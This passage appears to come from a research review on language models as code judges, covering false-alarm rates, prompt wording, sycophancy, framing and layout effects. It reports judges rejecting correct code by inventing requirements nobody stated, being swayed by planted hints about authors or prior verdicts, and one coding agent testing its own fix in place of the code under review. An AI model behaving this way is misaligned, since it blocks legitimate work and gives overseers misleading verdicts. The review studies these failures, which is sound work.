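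No experiment has separated these causes. One test would be to ask for an improved program after either verdict, so that the request no longer suggests the answer NO. There is evidence from security that wording alone can change how readily models flag code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that asking models to identify violations in C and C++ code raised their recall by 16 points compared with a neutral question, while asking them to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5 points.

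A longer answer doesn't necessarily change accuracy. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had models review modules written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For three models, he added an instruction to trace the logic step by step but still asked for the verdict first. Their answers became three times as long, and accuracy fell by one point on average.

Jin and Chen (2025) tried two prompts that left out the request for a fix. One had the model list the obligations in the description and check the code against each. The other had it describe what the program should do, then what the code does, and compare the two. With the second prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval solutions, up from 52% with the verdict-only prompt. The test included no buggy programs, so the increase, which Jin and Chen took as a reduction in bias, doesn't show whether the model judged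 better or just became more lenient. A prompt that made the model accept everything would have scored 100%.

The original prompts still affect current models, though false-alarm rates are much lower. Farrag repeated the main study in November 2026 with six small models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. On programs whose labels had passed an audit, the false-alarm rate was 10.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for a fix as well. All six models raised more false alarms with the full prompt, while the rate of missed bugs barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. Overall, the full prompt produced about 50% more false alarms than the verdict-only prompt, about the same relative increase as in the original study.

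Larger models seem less affected by the full prompt. It raised the share of correct programs that Claude Opus 5.5 rejected by 1.9 percentage points, to 3.8%, and the share that the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected by 7.8 points, to 18.6%.

### The reasons that models give

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false alarms by their main complaint.

| Complaint | What the model claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
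| Logic error | the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example of an input that fails | 48.2% |
| Added requirement | the code breaks a condition that the description doesn't contain | 14.1% |
| Boundary error | a limit is off by one, for example "<" where "≤" should stand | 13.2% |
| Misread specification | the code fails a requirement that the model has misunderstood | 11.7% |
| All others | for example speed, style, rounding or imagined crashes | 12.8% |

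Complaints about style and speed were rare, so the models weren't simply rejecting code they found inelegant or slow. The table's "logic error" category is broad, and mostly covers cases where a model called the program wrong without proving it. The models also gave each explanation after the verdict, so the categories describe how they justified a rejection, which may differ from what led to it.

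Some explanations don't support the verdict. When Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare verdicts with explanations, it found 61 contradictions in its own answers. In 93% of them, it had answered NO but described the code as fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it answered YES and then described a fault.

The shares can also count the same program several times. Farrag found that MBPP's 533 pairs contain only 91 distinct correct programs, so each appears about six times on average. Based on the published error rates, MBPP produced about three quarters of the false alarms under the two prompts that asked for explanations. One program with an unclear description could therefore add dozens of explanations to the same category.

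In Mahmud's chip-design test, models also misapplied the language's rules, objected to legal but newer syntax, and invented requirements about timing or coding conventions. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, read a sample of false alarms from eight older models. In 33% of the sample, the judge criticised statements that weren't in the code, or reported a requirement as missing although the code met it. In another 19%, it misunderstood a statement that was in the code. A clearer rule would probably not prevent these errors, because they come from misreading the code.

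Added requirements are different, because a clearer description can help. Suppose a description reads "return the largest number in a list" and the program is `return max(numbers)`. Python raises an error if the list is empty. A judge that rejects the program for this has added a requirement, since the description doesn't mention empty lists. But a careful human reviewer might raise the same point, and one extra clause in the description would settle how the program should handle an empty list.

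### When the rejection is fair

All these false-alarm rates may count some correct rejections as errors. One MBPP task is to find the smallest m such that m! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m) is a multiple of a given number n. For an input of 7, the official solution returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't a multiple of 7. A judge that rejects this program is right, but the original scoring counts its answer as a false alarm.

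Farrag looked for such cases among the 135 supposedly correct programs that had passed the label audit but that at least one of the six models had rejected under the full prompt. By running them on inputs that the descriptions allow, Farrag found real defects in 77. Another 29 had ambiguous descriptions, 23 turned out to have no defect, and the remaining six kept their earlier classification. Many of the defects were minor. Of the 39 that only this last check uncovered, 22 appeared only at numeric limits, such as when a number is too large for its type. But in 29 of those 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect.

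With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate under the full prompt fell from 16.0% to 5.9%, and the increase over the verdict-only prompt shrank from 5.4 points to 2.2. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for labeling errors mainly among rejected programs, so any defective program that all the models accepted is probably still labeled correct.

The objection is much weaker for the older models. Of HumanEval's 164 official solutions, 17 failed stronger tests. Even if GPT-4o had been right to reject all 17, it would still have rejected 103 (70%) of the other 147 under the full prompt. Farrag also scored the new models on the original items with their original labels. Under the full prompt, the new models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, while the original five models rejected an average of 60.7%. Both groups were scored against the same faulty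 labels, so the labels can't explain the difference.

A false alarm is worth rechecking before a team with its own rules counts it against the judge. Mahmud reports that in the chip-design test there was only one module that all 12 models got wrong, and the cause was a mismatch between its specification and the reference code.

### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen proposed using the fix as evidence. If the judge answers NO and supplies a corrected program, a filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the description. The outcome decides the verdict:

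- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing, and the verdict becomes YES.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the "fix" did damage, and the verdict also becomes YES.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the NO stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the collection's own tests and has the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in the prompt. If that settles nothing, the NO stands.

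Averaged over the five models, the false-alarm rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. But the rate of missed bugs rose slightly, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

These gains are partly circular, because the official solutions count as correct for passing the collection's tests, and the filter runs those same tests. A team that had such tests for new code could run them without asking a model. Farrag found a different problem with MBPP, whose published test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded without an error passed.

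Farrag then ran the filter with working tests and the six newer models. The filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of correct Python programs, lowering the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, but it also raised the rate of missed bugs from 0.8% to 1.2%. Replacing the hidden tests with the examples printed in the descriptions gave almost the same false-alarm rate, 8.5%, which largely answers the objection that the filter is circular. The replacement made little difference because 39 of the 62 reversals didn't depend on the tests. In those cases, the original and the fix gave the same outputs on all the generated inputs.

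Another limit of the filter is that it treats a fix that leaves behaviour unchanged as unnecessary. This matters more for project rules than for programming tasks, because many rules concern names, comments or structure, and obeying them shouldn't change behaviour. Suppose a judge correctly rejects a function for a badly named local variable, and its fix renames the variable. Both versions behave identically, so the filter would turn a correct verdict into a missed violation.

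A later method, *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026), doesn't run the code. It trains a small model to score how well a criticism fits a piece of code. If the criticism is valid, the score should fall after a repair aimed at the claimed fault and stay the same after an unrelated edit. In matched pairs, the method distinguished defective code from its repaired version 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In principle it could work for a naming rule, since a complaint about a name no longer applies once the name has changed, but Song and colleagues tested it on functional defects.

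A judge that is allowed to run code may not run the program it is judging. In a side experiment, Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-6.2 Astra as its model, review HumanEval programs under the full prompt. Codex accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 (18%) that the audit had labelled correct. In 168 of the 171 sessions where it ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which can't show whether the original was faulty.

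False alarms can also damage good code if someone applies the suggested changes. Of the fixes that models proposed in Farrag's study for programs without known defects, 29% failed the tests or didn't run. In the study by Cihan and colleagues, GPT-4o's suggestions broke about 10% of the correct HumanEval solutions and Gemini's about 12%.

### Why judges also miss faults

In these studies, most judges rejected too much code but missed few faults. Crupi and colleagues found less one-sided errors. They used 374 Java and Python problems from CoderEval, a collection of functions from real projects, after removing 86 with unreliable tests, including nine that even an empty function passed. Eight models wrote solutions and then judged them, along with the human-written originals. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests.

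GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, wrongly rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and passed 50% of the faulty ones. In Python, the figures were 54% and 35%. Its balanced accuracy was only about 61% in Java and 56% in Python, even though it used chain-of-thought reasoning before each verdict.

One likely reason the models missed many faults is that Crupi and colleagues tested them on code from models' failed attempts to solve the problem, which tends to look reasonable throughout. The buggy HumanEval programs instead contain faults that people planted in correct code. In a follow-up test, Crupi and colleagues planted small faults in 332 correct functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had both accepted, and each model flagged at least 88% of the altered versions.

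That recall is somewhat inflated. The researchers also rewrote the same functions without changing what they do, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, so it may have rejected some of the faulty functions without noticing the planted faults. Mahmud compares real and planted bugs more cleanly, using the same 42 chip designs for both. Twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones.

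Crupi and colleagues also read a sample of the missed faults. In 37% of them, the judges had overlooked visibly wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a check for empty values that the description required. In 32%, the prompt didn't show that the solution needed a particular object or function from elsewhere in the project. In 27%, the description was ambiguous. The last two causes would also affect a human reader given the same prompt.

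Crupi and colleagues report that all eight judges underrated human-written functions and mostly overrated model-written ones. They measured this by subtracting the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judge accepted. They had removed the human-written functions that failed the tests, so a judge could not overrate the rest. Most model-written functions failed, which left far more room to overrate them.

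Models may still be more likely to reject correct code when a human wrote it. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions but 28% of all correct Java functions, so it must have rejected fewer than 28% of the correct ones that models wrote. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. But models also solve easier problems more often, and correct solutions to easy problems may be easier to recognise. Comparing human and model solutions to the same problems would separate the two explanations.

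### False findings in an open search

The highest shares of false warnings come from a different task, in which an agent searches a whole project for security flaws. Semgrep, a company that sells code-analysis tools, gave this task to two coding agents in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex on o4-mini. Each agent searched 11 large Python web applications for six kinds of vulnerability, and Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 findings by hand.

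Only 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings (14%) and 21 of Codex's 115 (18%) were real flaws. Precision depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Claude Code was right in 13 of 59 reports that users could reach other people's data by changing an identifier, but in only 2 of 38 reports of SQL injection. To confirm SQL injection, the agent had to follow a user's input through several functions and files, and it often overlooked code along the way that made the input safe. Some false findings were harmless advice, such as a safer way to write a database query that was already safe.

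The remaining 86% and 82% are shares of the findings, not of the compliant code, although Semgrep calls them "false positive rates". The applications contain about 7,000 Python files, so even if each of Claude Code's 284 false findings concerned a different file, they would cover less than 1% of the possible combinations of file and vulnerability type. Real flaws are rare enough that such a low rate still produces mostly false warnings.

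Semgrep's prompt probably increased the number of false positives. Semgrep told the agent that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of the given type and asked it to find and fix them all. It used this text for every application and every type, so the claim must sometimes have been false. The claim hints at a fault even more strongly than the request for a fix in Jin and Chen's full prompt. Semgrep didn't test a neutral version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

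Newer results show much higher precision. In *3.5x more true positives* (2026), Semgrep reports 71% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 69% for GPT-5.5. Both models received a carefully tuned prompt that described the flaws, listed things to skip and suggested a search strategy. The projects also differed, so the improvement over 2025 can't be credited to the models alone. Recall was only 13% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.5.

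Semgrep also tested its own product, which uses conventional analysis to list places to examine and then has Opus 4.8 judge them one at a time. This task is closer to checking a given piece of code against a stated rule. Precision was 69%, slightly below the 71% Opus 4.8 reached with the tuned prompt, but recall was 44%, compared with 13%. Semgrep has an obvious interest in this result, but the result fits the explanation that the agents missed most flaws because they never examined the code containing them.

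## How does the wording of the rule and the question change the verdict?

Asking for a fix can make a model readier to reject code, even though the rule stays the same. Other parts of the prompt can have similar effects. Take a rule for Python code, "Call `close()` on every file that the function opens", and this function:

```
def read_config(path):
    f = open(path)
    text = f.read()
    f.close()
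    return text
```

The function obeys the rule. The table shows four ways to change the wording of the prompt.

| What changes | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the rule | adding "even if an error occurs" | yes, because an error in `f.read()` would skip `f.close()` |
| Direction of the question | "Does the code follow the rule?" instead of "Does the code break the rule?" | no, although the correct reply changes from NO to YES |
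| Tone | adding "An unclosed file can bring down the server" | no |
| Hints about the answer | adding "A senior engineer wrote this" or "The linter found no problems" | no, if the judge is supposed to rely on the code alone |

A good judge would respond only to the first change. In experiments, models respond to all four.

### Rewordings with the same meaning

Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025), in *Beyond prompting*, tested how much rewording a question without changing its meaning affects a model's verdict. The rule was that a Java method must not contain a security vulnerability. They wrote ten requests, such as "Check the code below for any vulnerabilities", and an inverted form of each, which asked whether the code was free from vulnerabilities. They used each of the 20 requests with and without an instruction to think step by step, for a total of 40 prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and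 Llama 2 7B answered each prompt ten times for each of 154 methods, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. The models replied in free text, and converting the 123,200 replies into verdicts took 350 hours of work.

Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-3.5's F1 varied by ten points across the ten rewordings, and the highest and lowest scores came from two almost identical questions. The table adds the false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy, calculated from the published counts.

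| Request to GPT-3.5 | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" | 99% | 90% | 68% | 54% |
| "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" | 63% | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| All ten requests to find vulnerabilities | 85% | 84% | 64% | 50% |
| All ten inverted requests | 77% | 72% | 62% | 52% |

The first question has a much higher F1 than the second, but it did not help GPT-3.5 tell vulnerable methods from repaired ones. It made the model flag nearly everything, which can produce a high F1. On a test set that is half violations, a judge that flags every item has an F1 of 67%.

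The same problem affects the comparison with the inverted requests. Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that asking about the absence of vulnerabilities made GPT-3.5 worse, and its F1 fell for most of the pairs. But the false-alarm rate fell by more than recall did, so balanced accuracy was slightly higher. Llama 2's F1 rose by up to 5 points with some inverted requests and fell by 8 with another, but its scores mean little because it gave no clear verdict in about a quarter of cases. Its highest F1, 69%, covers only 19 methods, because Llama 2 gave no verdict on the other 135.

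Some of the variation is noise. With the same wording, GPT-3.5's F1 differed by up to 7 points depending on whether the researchers used its first reply or the majority answer from ten replies.

Both models are very old, so Hinrichs and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, using the wordings that had worked best. Precision was again about 50%, the same as guessing would give on this test set. These models are now outdated too. The study shows that trivial rewording can change how often a weak judge flags code, but it can't show how much rewording affects a judge that is good at the task.

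Negative questions can also make a yes-or-no answer ambiguous. If the question is "Does the code below have no vulnerabilities?", a bare "No" could mean that the code has none or that it has some. Verdicts such as VIOLATION and COMPLIANT avoid this ambiguity whether the question is positive or negative.

### Framing, earlier verdicts and authors

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* includes newer models and a more controlled comparison. The code stayed fixed while the researchers changed the text around it. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, along with their repaired versions, and 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python functions. Each change had a reassuring form and an alarming form:

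- Framing: one pair of prompts stressed either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage from a missed vulnerability. Another pair asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them.
- Earlier verdict: the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. A milder pair said that the code had passed or failed its checks.
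- Author: the prompt named the author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Another pair contrasted a prolific contributor with a newcomer whose earlier work had been rejected for inefficiency.

The researchers measured susceptibility by comparing the two forms:

susceptibility = |recall with the alarming text − recall with the reassuring text| ÷ recall with a neutral prompt

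Averaged over models, languages and wordings, susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. These figures are relative to recall with a neutral prompt, so if a model finds 60% of the vulnerabilities with that prompt, a susceptibility of 33% means a gap of 20 percentage points in recall.

The next table shows results on the C and C++ functions for one pair of prompts of each kind. The first number in each cell is the change in recall from the reassuring to the alarming text, and the second is the change in the false-alarm rate, both in percentage points.

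| Model | "Identify violations" instead of "verify compliance" | Marked VULNERABLE instead of SAFE | Junior developer instead of security engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +15 / +11 | +9 / +9 | +13 / +13 |
| Llama 3.3 | +30 / +26 | +41 / +45 | +18 / +18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +22 / +20 | +25 / +20 | +17 / +16 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +30 / +30 | +28 / +24 | +22 / +23 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +26 / +15 | −9 / −14 | +24 / +25 |
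| GPT-5.2 | +11 / +14 | −9 / −11 | −4 / −6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +17 / +23 | +28 / +32 | −1 / −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6 / +8 | +4 / +5 | +4 / +3 |

Every model flagged more code when the question was about violations. The hints had less consistent effects, and GPT-5.2 flagged less code when the prompt said that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable.

Individual verdicts can also change when the average barely does. Claude's recall was almost the same whether the code's author was described as a junior developer or a security engineer, but its verdicts differed on 27 vulnerable functions. It caught 12 of these only when the author was the junior developer and 15 only when it was the security engineer.

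The author and an earlier verdict had larger effects for flaws that require following the program's state, such as a division by zero, than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The author changed recall by an average of 17 points for the former and 9 for the latter. Project rules that need interpretation may be similarly affected, though the study did not test any.

### Willingness to flag and ability to detect

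Precision on the C and C++ functions stayed between 49% and 55% whatever the surrounding text said. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50%. Across all models and prompts, a one-point change in recall went with a 0.99-point change in the false-alarm rate, the share of repaired functions that were flagged. If the alarming text had made the models better at finding flaws, recall would have risen more than the false-alarm rate, and precision would have gone up. The wording therefore changed how willing the models were to flag code much more than their ability to detect vulnerabilities.

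GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named a security engineer as the author. It identified the actual flaw in two of them, came close in two more, and was clearly wrong about the flaw in the other five.

The two rates probably match almost perfectly only on tests like this one, where the models could hardly tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Anything that made them flag more code therefore affected both versions about equally. When a model can tell good code from bad, the two rates can change by different amounts. For example, when asking for a fix made GPT-4o stricter on HumanEval, nearly all of its additional flags were false alarms.

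When recall and the false-alarm rate both rise by 20 points, the measured violation rate also rises by 20 points, whatever the true rate is. A team that rewords the judge's prompt between two versions of a coding agent could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in the agent.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* treats all these effects as biases, which is debatable for some of them. The text about the benefit of recognising safe code also mentioned delays caused by false alarms, and it lowered recall on C and C++ by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt. The text about missed vulnerabilities left recall almost unchanged. A reviewer who is told that false alarms cause delays has some reason to demand more evidence before flagging anything. A report from a reliable scanner is also evidence about the code, but in the experiment every function received the same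 report, so it could not help a model tell which functions were vulnerable.

Newer models may be no less suggestible, although the evidence comes from tasks other than code. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave judges twelve tests of bias, including tests for the effects of position and sentiment. Among the 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. The figure was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

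### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model asked to review code may adopt the developer's existing opinion of it, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) tested this in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, using 175 samples for each of four code smells. The models rated each smell from "none" to "critical".

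A neutral prompt asked only for a rating. Three leading prompts each included a different claim: that the user was certain the code was clean, that the code followed all the SOLID principles, and that a static analysis tool had found nothing. The leading prompts changed between 38% and 73% of the verdicts compared with the neutral prompt, depending on the model and the code smell. When the prompt included the static analysis claim, neither model found any cases of feature envy.

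All three prompts also told the model to answer "none", so the experiment measured obedience to an instruction as well as agreement with an opinion. A remark such as "I think this is fine" might have much less effect.

Many of the changed verdicts were also improvements. With the leading prompts, Qwen answered "none" for all 175 feature envy samples. This changed its verdict on 127 of them, so it must have reported the smell in those 127 under the neutral prompt. The full dataset has only 42 real cases of feature envy, so at least 85 of those changes replaced a false alarm with the right answer. Always answering "none" is useless for detecting the smell, but Qwen also did poorly under the neutral prompt.

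Fahad and colleagues propose a template that presents the user's remark as an unverified claim, tells the model to go through a checklist of signs of the smell, and bases the rating on how many are present. With this template, the share of changed verdicts fell to between 13% and 46%. Qwen's recall on overly large classes rose from between 3% and 6% with the leading prompts to 56%, with a precision of 46%.

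The template probably helps, but it isn't clear which part is responsible. Besides the checklist, it adds the warning about the user's remark, a new role for the model and a rule for choosing the rating. The requested output also puts the rating before the reasoning, so a model that returned only this output would give its rating before writing down any evidence. Fahad and colleagues do not report the neutral prompt's precision and recall, so it is unclear whether the template is better than leaving the user's opinion out, which is easier when the team controls the prompt.

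### Does a fuller rule help?

A better description of the violation can help a model recognise it, unlike a change of tone. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tested this on mistakes that recur throughout the Linux kernel, such as allocating memory with one function and forgetting to release it with the matching one. The test set had 770 faulty functions and their repaired versions, covering 80 kinds of mistake.

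Six models judged this code with no rule, with an example repair of the same mistake, with a rule written by a security expert, with a rule in a standard format, or with both the formatted rule and the example. A language model derived the formatted rules from the example repairs. Each formatted rule named the function or piece of code that programmers misuse, the required action, the harm that results from a mistake, and any limits on where the rule applies.

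The table gives the share of pairs in which the model judged both versions correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No rule | Example | Expert's rule | Formatted rule | Formatted rule and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 37% | 78% | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% | 72% | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama 4 | 17% | 64% | 73% | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 63% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
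| GPT-4.1 nano | 20% | 51% | 68% | 70% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 17% | 39% | 58% | 53% | 55% |

The formatted rule raised o4-mini's recall from 85% to 93%, while its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published precision, fell from about 54% to 10%. If the rule had only changed how readily the model flagged code, both rates would have moved in the same direction. Part of the gain comes from asking an easier question, because without a rule the models had to look for any bug, and a repaired function may still contain another one.

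All six models did better with a rule stated in words than with only an example repair. A repair shows one case, along with many details unrelated to the mistake, and the model has to work out which details matter. Adding the example to the formatted rule more than doubled the length of the prompt, but it raised the larger models' scores by at most one point and lowered GPT-4.1 nano's by 13 points.

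For five of the six models, the formatted rules also worked slightly better than the experts' rules, by 2 to 6 points. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the content. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* notes that experts can narrow a rule by accident. One expert might write that a buffer needs to be released, and another that it needs to be released "in the error path". A judge that follows the second version literally would pass a function that releases the buffer only there. The paper also warns that overly abstract rules cause false alarms, while overly detailed rules fit only the case they were based on.

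### Definitions, examples and exceptions

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos, 2026) compared ways of expanding a short rule. The study gave five models 42 Java functions and 16 security practices for handling a program's input. The bare prompt contained only the official description of the practice. Another version added the catalogue numbers of related weaknesses and short examples of violations, and a third stated when the practice counted as followed and when it did not.

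Yarotskyi and colleagues conclude that the explicit conditions made the assessments more reliable. A fourth version added the source code of every function that the judged function called. This code can reveal checks made outside the judged function, but too much of it could introduce noise. All 42 functions came from one benchmark, so the results may differ on other code.

The conditions for following and breaking a rule have to cover every case. For checking input on the server, the prompt defined the rule as followed if the method ran on the server and did the check there, and as not followed if the method relied only on checks in the user's browser. A method that neither checks its input nor relies on browser checks meets neither condition, although it clearly breaks the rule. It is safest to define one outcome precisely and assign all remaining cases to the other.

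Longer definitions don't help every model or every rule. In the SOLID study, one-line hints gave the best results on only two of the five principles. Evidence from outside code suggests that model size matters. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared basic prompts, prompts with detailed criteria and prompts that asked for reasoning, mostly on whether chatbot answers were harmful. Models with at least 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) generally did best with the more elaborate prompts, especially those that asked for reasoning. Most smaller models gained nothing from the extra guidance. The smaller models in that study are far weaker than current ones, so the size threshold is probably out of date.

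Exceptions belong in the prompt too. The jOOQ tool's prompt left out the exception for log tables, and one sentence stating it would probably have helped more than a page of general explanation.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

The rule about `close()` exists to prevent files from being left open. Its wording fits this purpose only roughly, as a second function shows:

```
def read_config(path):
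    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

Python closes the file at the end of a `with` block, even after an error. The function therefore serves the rule's purpose but breaks its wording, since it never calls `close()`. The earlier version follows the wording but not the purpose, because it skips its `close()` call if reading fails.

If the labels follow the rule's purpose, a judge that applies the rule literally will wrongly flag the new version and miss the violation in the old one. The measured violation rate will be too high when the wording forbids more than the purpose requires, and too low when it forbids less.

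Models are inconsistent about whether they apply a rule literally or allow exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro excused an agent for editing a file it had not read but had just created, while the jOOQ tool applied its rule exactly as written. RuVerBench came close to testing whether an instruction can control this by using strict and flexible prompts, but the prompts' effects differed from model to model.

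Rewriting the rule so that its literal meaning matches its purpose is more dependable: "Make sure that every file the function opens is closed, even if an error occurs. A `with` block satisfies this rule." No wording covers every case, so the prompt can also specify whether the literal meaning or the purpose takes priority when they conflict. The people who label the test set need the same instruction, or the judge's score will partly reflect disagreement with the labelers about what the rule means.

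### One criterion or several?

A prompt can also split a long rule into smaller questions, each with its own verdict. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from grading essays, biology answers and harmful chatbot replies rather than code. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of having a model grade such texts and checked the results against expert grades. A single rubric gave the most accurate grades overall, and splitting it into separate criteria was consistently less accurate. Grading with a list of items had no consistent advantage either, though Dev and colleagues think it may help small models or tasks with many separate criteria.

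These were mostly numerical grades, so the result may not carry over to yes-or-no verdicts on code. But splitting can hurt there too, because each part of the rule is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a rule has five parts, code breaks the rule if it breaks any of them, and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 3% on each part. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate for the whole rule is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

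Splitting can also lower recall. The rule about files might be split into two questions, whether the function opens a file and whether the file can stay open. The code breaks the rule only if both answers are yes. If the judge answers each question correctly for 95% of violations, and its errors are again independent, it catches about 90% of them (0.95 × 0.95).

Asking one question about the whole rule avoids this build-up of errors, but only if the model considers every part of the rule. Splitting the rule into several questions is more promising when its parts are separate obligations, such as closing files and checking input, because the developer also learns which one the code breaks.

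## How do layout and irrelevant details change the verdict?

Two prompts can contain the same rule, question and code, word for word, and still differ in layout. One may put its headings in capitals, and another may mark them with the # signs of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A third may pack everything into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data:

```
{"rule": "Write method names in lowerCamelCase.",
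 "code": "static boolean checkperfectsquare(int n) {\n    int root
  = (int) Math.sqrt(n);\n    return root * root == n;\n}"}
```

None of this should affect the verdict. But JSON changes the text the model receives, because every line break becomes `\n` and every quotation mark gets a backslash.

### Separators, Markdown and JSON

Early models were very sensitive to prompt layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested equivalent formats that differed only in separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with solved examples in the prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points.

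A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, switching to a different format put it at least 2 points behind 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, the leads under both formats were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one format could have found significant evidence that either model was better.

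*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts written in plain text, Markdown, and the data formats JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), no format was best everywhere, and the more capable model was less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

Eliav tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each had to write a text that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as words to include or the number of paragraphs. Eliav presented the rules as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. No model did reliably better with Markdown, and one open model did better with plain text. Eliav also moved the rules between the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and the user's message. With 160 rules, placement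 mattered at least as much as format for four of the five models, but the better placement varied by model.

Format mattered more in very long prompts. When models had to recall facts from a long document, accuracy stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell by different amounts for different formats. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy varied by 48 points between formats. The average trajectory in RuVerBench is shorter than this, but finding a step that an agent skipped is harder than recalling a fact, so a judge may lose accuracy at shorter lengths. Eliav's tasks didn't include verdicts on code, but the results suggest that no layout is a safe default for every model.

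### Order and labels

There is little direct evidence on whether the rule should come before or after the code. Most language models process text from start to end, so a model given the rule first can use it while processing the code. Putting the code first can save money when a judge checks the same code against many rules in separate calls, because many providers can reuse their processing of the part these prompts share at the start.

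The order of the answer options may matter too ("YES or NO" against "NO or YES"). The closest evidence comes from a different task, in which a judge sees two answers to a coding problem and picks the better one. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used 5,352 such pairs, each with one correct and one faulty answer. On the pairs of generated programs, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B picked the correct answer 61% of the time when it came first and 44% when it came second. Qwen3 4B had the opposite tendency, picking the correct answer 68% of the time when it came first and 75% when it came second. Both models are very small, and a stronger judge may depend less on order.

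The names of the answers can affect how closely a judge follows an unusual rule. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 judges decide whether requests to a chatbot were safe under a written policy. On one dataset, changes to the policy should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers named the answers "A" and "B" instead of "Safe" and "Unsafe" and removed every mention of safety from the prompt, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, and their F1 under the ordinary policy stayed about the same.

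The judges had apparently been applying their own definition of safety. Something similar may happen when a team's coding rule contradicts common practice, and neutral labels would be an easy remedy to try. However, Alloula and colleagues did not test code, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the other wording they removed.

### Where the verdict stands in the answer

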